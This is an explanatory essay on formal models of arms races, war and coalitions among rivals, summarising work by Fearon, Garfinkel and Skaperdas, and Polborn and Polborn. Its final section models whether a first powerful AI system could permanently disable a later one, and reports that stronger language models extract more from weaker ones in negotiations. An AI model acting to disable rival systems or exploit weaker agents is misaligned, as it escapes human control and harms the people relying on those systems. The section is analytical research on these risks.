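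For the weaker side, the corresponding figure is only 2%, because war reduces its expected income this period from 10 units to 8. So the weaker side may be the first to gain on average from fighting. For example, if the stronger side's advantage comes from a skill ratio of 9, each side spends 9 units a period on arms at γ = 1. If only one future period matters, and it counts 90% as much as the present, war saves each side 8.1 units, which is enough to make war worthwhile for the weaker side but not for the stronger one.

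The stronger side could then keep the peace by transferring resources to the weaker side. The weaker side would need at least 6.1 extra units to accept, and the stronger side would give up to 9.9. With two future periods, however, the weaker side would need 13.4 units and the stronger side would give no more than 2.6, so no transfer would satisfy both.

These figures assume that victory removes the rival forever, no new rival appears, and the sides can't make a binding agreement to disarm. They also assume that each side cares only about its average income. A weaker side that feared ruin would be unlikely to accept a 90% chance of it to save money on arms.

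Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out a two-period case with equal sides, in which war also destroys part of the second period's output and the sides split the savings from peace equally. At γ = 1, if the second period counts as much as the first, war is the better choice for each side when it destroys less than 20% of output. If the second period counts half as much, that threshold falls to 14%. Caring more about the future therefore makes war more attractive, whereas in many models of repeated cooperation it helps keep the peace.

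### How many arms make an attack unprofitable?

In Fearon's (2011) *Arming and Arms Races*, two countries decide at the same time in each period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms last forever, and the loser of a war is eliminated.

In the simplest version, an attacker is certain to win if it has at least k times as many arms as its rival, and certain to lose otherwise. Suppose both have a units. If one builds another unit and the other doesn't, the first has a + 1 units against a. It still can't attack successfully if

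a + 1 < ka, or a > 1/(k - 1)

Both countries therefore build up to the smallest whole number of arms above 1/(k - 1) and then stop, provided conquest is worth the cost of arming and they care enough about the future. They stop at one unit each if an attacker needs three times its rival's arms (k = 3), at two if it needs twice as many, at three if it needs 1.5 times as many, and at 11 if it needs 1.1 times as many. The easier it is to attack, the more arms both sides need before one extra unit is no longer enough for conquest.

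A unit here means the amount a country can build before its rival notices and reacts. If a unit is 100 tanks and k is 1.5, each country builds 300 tanks. If better monitoring reduces the unit to 50 tanks, each needs only 150. Monitoring can therefore reduce arms even without a treaty.

Richardson's arms race was stable if restraint outweighed reaction. In Fearon's model, arms stop rising once a surprise increase no longer makes an attack worthwhile. Neither side could safely stop sooner, so Fearon sees no role for a treaty that only sets a lower limit. But if arms are expensive to maintain, the two sides may be able to agree to reduce them together from a level higher than they need.

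A small lead can disappear on its own. Suppose k is 1.5 and one country has five units against its rival's four. The leader can't attack, but it could with six against four. It wants to build only if its rival doesn't, and the rival wants to build only if the leader might. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random whether to build. With typical values from Fearon's examples, the leader builds less than 1% of the time and its rival 93% of the time, so they will probably return to equality.

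### When the outcome of an attack is uncertain

Fearon's more general version turns arms into a probability of winning. If a country wins a war, its income rises by a fraction β, which also takes account of the cost of the war. With an income of 1 in peace, a country that has a probability p of winning prefers an attack to lasting peace if

p(1 + β) > 1, or p > 1/(1 + β)

A country with a 90% chance of winning leaves its rival alone only if conquest would add less than a ninth to its income. Such an unequal balance can last if the rival has little worth taking, or if war would destroy most of what the rival has.

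The weaker country might also pay to avoid an attack. Suppose each country has an income of 100 units and β is 0.8. If the stronger country has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.9 × 180 = 162 units per period from an attack. The weaker country expects only 18, so it would rather give up 62 units and keep 38. Fearon calls this coercion rather than war. The payment preserves the peace, but the weaker side loses resources, just as it would in a series of small defeats.

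The prospect of an arms race can lead to war. In one of Fearon's examples, conquest raises income by 80%, building a unit costs half of one period's income, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. At γ = 1, both countries build three units and stop. At γ = 2, they would need six units each. If they start with none, they would rather fight at even odds than pay for the build-up. If they already have four each, they build the last two and remain at peace.

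Fearon also gives a partial analysis of countries that have different aims. If only one wants more territory, the other has more reason to arm, because it needs to deter an attack. The country that wants territory has little reason to pay for arms that its rival will match. In five numerical examples, the most likely outcome by far is that only the defender arms and the race ends, and the chance of war is between 0.2% and 1.5%. But if both have already built one unit of arms, the chance of war can reach 46%.

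A difference in building speed is more dangerous. Under the ratio form, if one country builds twice as fast as the other and both keep building, the ratio of their arms stays at 2 to 1, so the faster country gains nothing by waiting. With β = 0.8 and γ = 1, it attacks at the start if it builds more than 1.25 times as fast as its rival. With a smaller advantage, both build at first, but war becomes possible later because neither can be sure whether the other will keep building.

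In the two-front model, researchers inferred peace from the absence of an equilibrium. In Fearon's model, peace is an equilibrium in which neither side gains by attacking, so it's better evidence that an unequal balance could last. However, Fearon doesn't model bargaining, and his results for unequal countries are incomplete.

### When a third side could join

A third side can protect a weak one, because the strongest may be unable to defeat the other two together. Suppose three members of a ruling group have 24, 27 and 49 units of power. In peace, they divide the benefits of office in proportion to their power.

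Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied groups like this, assuming that the more powerful side always wins. The two weaker members together have 24 + 27 = 51 units, enough to eliminate the strongest. But the weakest would then face a partner with 27 units and lose everything, so it refuses to help. For the same reason, neither weaker member will join the strongest, so all three survive.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) replaces the certain outcome with the ratio form. It also lets one member start a fight alone, after which the third member can join either side or stay out. A winner can always attack its former partner later. The table applies these rules to the same three members.

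| Decisiveness (γ) | Who gains by starting a fight | Share in peace | Expected share after starting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Weakest, against both others | 24% | 29% |
| 1.2 | Nobody | - | - |
| 2 | Strongest, against the middle member | 49% | 62% |
| 8 | Middle member, against the strongest | 27% | 42% |

At γ = 2, the weakest member stays out when the strongest attacks the middle one. Joining the middle member would give it a 23% chance of final victory, but staying out gives it 25%, because it then has to win only one fight.

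At γ = 8, the weakest member would still refuse to plan an attack on the strongest, because it can keep 24% of the resources in peace, while joining an attack gives it only a 16% chance of taking everything. But the middle member can force it into war by attacking anyway. Peace is then no longer possible, and the weakest joins because staying out would leave it with only a 0.6% chance of taking everything.

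Polborn and Polborn conclude that peace among three members is rare and requires intermediate decisiveness (γ). When γ is below 1, the weakest member always wants to fight, and when γ is very high, unilateral attacks like the one above become profitable. Even at intermediate values, most distributions of power lead to war.

Losses from war can break up a group of three even when they would stabilise a group of two. Suppose that γ is 1.2 and every fight destroys 4.5% of the prize. After eliminating the weakest member, the two stronger ones would keep the peace with each other, because another fight would destroy too much of the prize. This makes it worthwhile for them to attack the weakest together, which raises their expected shares slightly, from 27% to 27.1% and from 49% to 49.2%.

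Polborn and Polborn illustrate this effect with powers of 10, 40 and 50 at γ = 2.2, which they describe as peaceful without costs. But under their own rules, the strongest member would gain by attacking the middle one. The weakest would stay out, and the strongest would win everything 60% of the time, compared with its 50% share in peace. Their maps of peaceful balances may therefore include some that wouldn't last.

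The model also leaves out payments to avoid a fight, which could preserve some of these balances. Nor does a winner gain the loser's strength. If it did, the other members would have more reason to stop an attack early.

### Contests between AI systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether the first very powerful AI system could permanently disable a later one. In their basic model, the first system succeeds if its attack is ready before the later system's defence, which happens if preparing the attack takes less time than the later system's lag plus the time that system needs to prepare its defence.

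Nobody knows these times, so the model uses probability distributions. Suppose the best estimates are 60 days for the attack, 30 for the defence and 20 for the lag. The defence would then be ready ten days before the attack. But if each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten days, the attack has a 28% chance of coming first. That is also the chance of a single winner if the first system attacks whenever it can. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relax this assumption in later versions, where a system may hold back if the consequences of a failed attack would be bad enough.

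The result is only as accurate as the estimates, and there is little evidence to base them on. The model also leaves out bargaining, which might let both systems avoid a damaging attack.

Experiments on bargaining between language models suggest that a weaker system may get poor terms. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable models increased the total gains from an agreement, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents. Giving models more computation to reason before answering didn't reliably improve their results.

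Differences in capability were less disruptive when the models bargained over a treaty than when they divided items or decided how to spend a shared budget. These games measured how agents divide the gains from agreement, so they don't show whether a stronger system would prefer to fight.
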